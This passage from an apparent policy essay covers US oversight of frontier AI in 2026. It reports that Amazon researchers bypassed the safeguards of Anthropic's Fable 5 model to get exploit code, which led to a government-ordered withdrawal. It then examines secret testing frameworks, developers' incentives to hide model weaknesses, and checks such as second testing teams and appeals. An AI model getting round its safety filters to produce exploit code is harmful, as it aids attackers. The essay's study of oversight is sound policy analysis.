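The halt in publishing continued after the work on the order ended. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, found that the centre had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry as a result, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Some work still became public in October, when Scale AI released the DualChem chemistry results under its partnership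 with the centre.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

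The department then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the restrictions as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said officials had warned Anthropic and acted "reluctantly" after its chief executive refused to fix or pull the model. A source close to the company told Fortune that the warning came with no earlier sign of concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

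The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company says all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

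If so, the withdrawal prevented very little. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and the government does not appear to have published a technical finding of its own. Anthropic also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so readers have only Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

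### The unpublished testing framework

The White House said it had finished its voluntary framework for testing new models by the August 1 deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 9, when a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release, the largest companies had read it but most open-source developers had not.

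CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say his company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

Officials have a security reason to hide the test questions. It is less clear that they have one for hiding the rules of the process, since they have already shown them to several large companies. A small developer that has never seen the rules can't prepare for a review or tell whether its competitors got easier terms.

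### What companies will hand over afterwards

Whether a developer saves money by hiding its model's weaknesses from the government depends on how likely disclosure and silence each are to lead to a forced withdrawal, though some developers may conclude that the less the government knows, the better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer finds a gap in its biological safeguards and that a forced withdrawal of the model would cost $900 million. If it tells the government, there is a 2% chance that officials order a withdrawal, so reporting costs $18 million on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that somebody else reports the gap, and officials who learn of it that way order a withdrawal half the time. Silence therefore costs $45 million on average, so the developer should report the gap.

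If officials ordered a withdrawal half the time even when the developer reported the gap itself, reporting would cost $450 million on average, and a company that cared only about money would say nothing. Its willingness to report depends largely on whether officials treat it better when it comes forward than when someone else exposes the gap. The June case doesn't settle this, because Amazon reported the weakness.

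So far the companies have promised more cooperation. When the export controls ended, Anthropic offered designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of serious misuse patterns. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the commerce secretary wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity.

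Companies had little choice about some of this. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A company under that sort of pressure can deliver a model on time and still be slow to disclose a model's answer that worried its own biologists.

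The supply-chain case may also make developers with strict biological filters hesitant to let agencies use their models in routine work, because the department used Claude's refusals at one agency as evidence of unreliability. However, Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited.

### Would firewalls have prevented this?

Hersman's proposed centre would have firewalls to keep companies' reports away from regulators and the police, but these would not have stopped either action against Anthropic. The June controls followed a phone call from Amazon to the Treasury, not a government test or a report from Anthropic. The supply-chain designation came from contract negotiations and the department's experience as a customer.

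A strict firewall between CAISI and the office that administers export controls might have prolonged the June withdrawal. Both belong to the Commerce Department, which may make a developer nervous about giving CAISI a model without safeguards. But Anthropic needed the government to accept its repairs, and with a firewall, CAISI's researchers could not have helped by telling enforcement officials what they found.

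Firewalls would still protect a developer whose report of a suspicious customer also revealed that its own model had helped. But they don't restrict how officials use information from other sources. For protection against that, companies need limits on the enforcement powers themselves, such as a requirement that officials give written reasons and an expiry date for emergency orders.

### Checks that keep the evidence secret

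| Check | What it can catch | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summaries | Tests that never took place, long delays | Bad evidence, or doubts that the summary leaves out |
| Published criteria | Favouritism and shifting standards | Mistakes in applying the criteria to a secret test |
| Cleared legislators | Policies that don't follow from the findings | Most technical errors |
| Cleared inspectors | Skipped procedures, suppressed disagreement | Bad science done by the book |
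| A second cleared team | Faulty setups and scoring | Errors in intelligence that both teams rely on |
| Recorded predictions | Habitual exaggeration or complacency | Errors about very rare events |
| Appeals by developers | Mistaken or excessive restrictions | Dangerous models that an agency wrongly cleared |

Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress. A summary for biology could give the number of models tested in a year, how many raised concern, how long the tests took and how often agencies disagreed. With only a few developers taking part, readers might guess which model had failed, so the agency should publish yearly totals after the developers have had time to respond. A summary can also mislead, as in October 2002, when the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the doubts in the classified estimate.

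Officials can publish criteria for what would trigger a restriction without revealing any test questions. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging ways around cyber safeguards. Its criteria are how much an attacker gains over existing tools, across how many tasks, with how much effort, and how easily others could find the same method. Had the scale been in use in June, Anthropic would have argued for a low score on the first criterion, and officials could have said exactly where they disagreed. The same criteria would suit biology with little change, though officials shouldn't leave the scoring to the companies it would apply to.

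Members of Congress can read secret evidence without a clearance, but few have the time or training to test it. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. An agency's inspector general can interview staff and look for missing records or dissenting views. But the president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and is harder to intimidate, although intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests.

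The companies that signed the September accord agreed to place outside experts in their development teams, with the power to report problems. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares these experts to international nuclear inspectors. They could notice if a developer hid a dangerous result from the government. They would need clearances and an agency willing to share its evidence before they could check the government's side.

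### Repeating the test and scoring the testers

A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls for federally funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, to test models against the classified cyber benchmarks. The NSA's director now helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The centres would report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or is "undetermined", and the director would still make the final decision. The proposal suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year.

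These centres take no money from developers, but the Defense Department sponsors the ones the proposal names. Anthropic could reasonably doubt their neutrality while it was suing that department. A biological version might instead use an Energy Department laboratory, or let the developer choose from several approved teams.

The second team should write its own questions before it sees the first team's. Suppose each team misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If half of each team's errors come from intelligence that both use, both will miss it about 11% of the time. A second team is therefore most useful if it can also question the underlying reports.

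Assessors can make their judgement easier to check by writing down dated predictions with probabilities. They might predict that a freely downloadable model will match this one within nine months, or that a second team will reach the same verdict. An inspector can keep the predictions sealed and later compare them with events. If assessors gave 20 unrelated predictions an 80% probability each and only 10 came true, a result that bad would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of happening if the probabilities were right.

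This doesn't work for the most important prediction, which is how much a model raises the chance of an attack. If assessors say a model adds a 1% chance of an attack each year and the truth is 0.1%, ten years without an attack would do little to reveal the error, because the probability of that is about 90% at the first figure and 99% at the second. A warning may also lead the developer to add a safeguard that prevents the attack, which would make a correct assessor look wrong.

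### Giving developers a way to appeal

Courts are slow and tend to defer to the government on national security. The Washington ruling came 206 days after Hegseth's determination, long enough for a developer to release two more models at the recent pace of one every 75 days. Steptoe reports that the judges asked only whether his determination was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. They also held that the department had skipped steps required before acting, but that this did not change the outcome. Export controls are even harder to challenge, because the law behind them exempts most decisions from the usual court review.

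A faster appeal could go to a cleared panel whose members had no part in the original decision. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after ten days unless the agency gave the panel written reasons. Under that rule, the June controls would have expired on June 22 unless officials had justified them to the panel in writing.

The developer should at least see the unclassified evidence. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer such evidence before the president made it give up wind farms near a naval site. For the classified evidence, the panel could adopt Britain's system of special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who may read secret evidence and argue for the party who can't see it. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that party after reading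 it, so the developer's engineers should explain beforehand which mistakes to look for.

A developer will not appeal a decision that its model is safe, so someone else needs the right to appeal. The second testing team is the obvious choice because it will have seen the evidence and gains nothing from the model's release.
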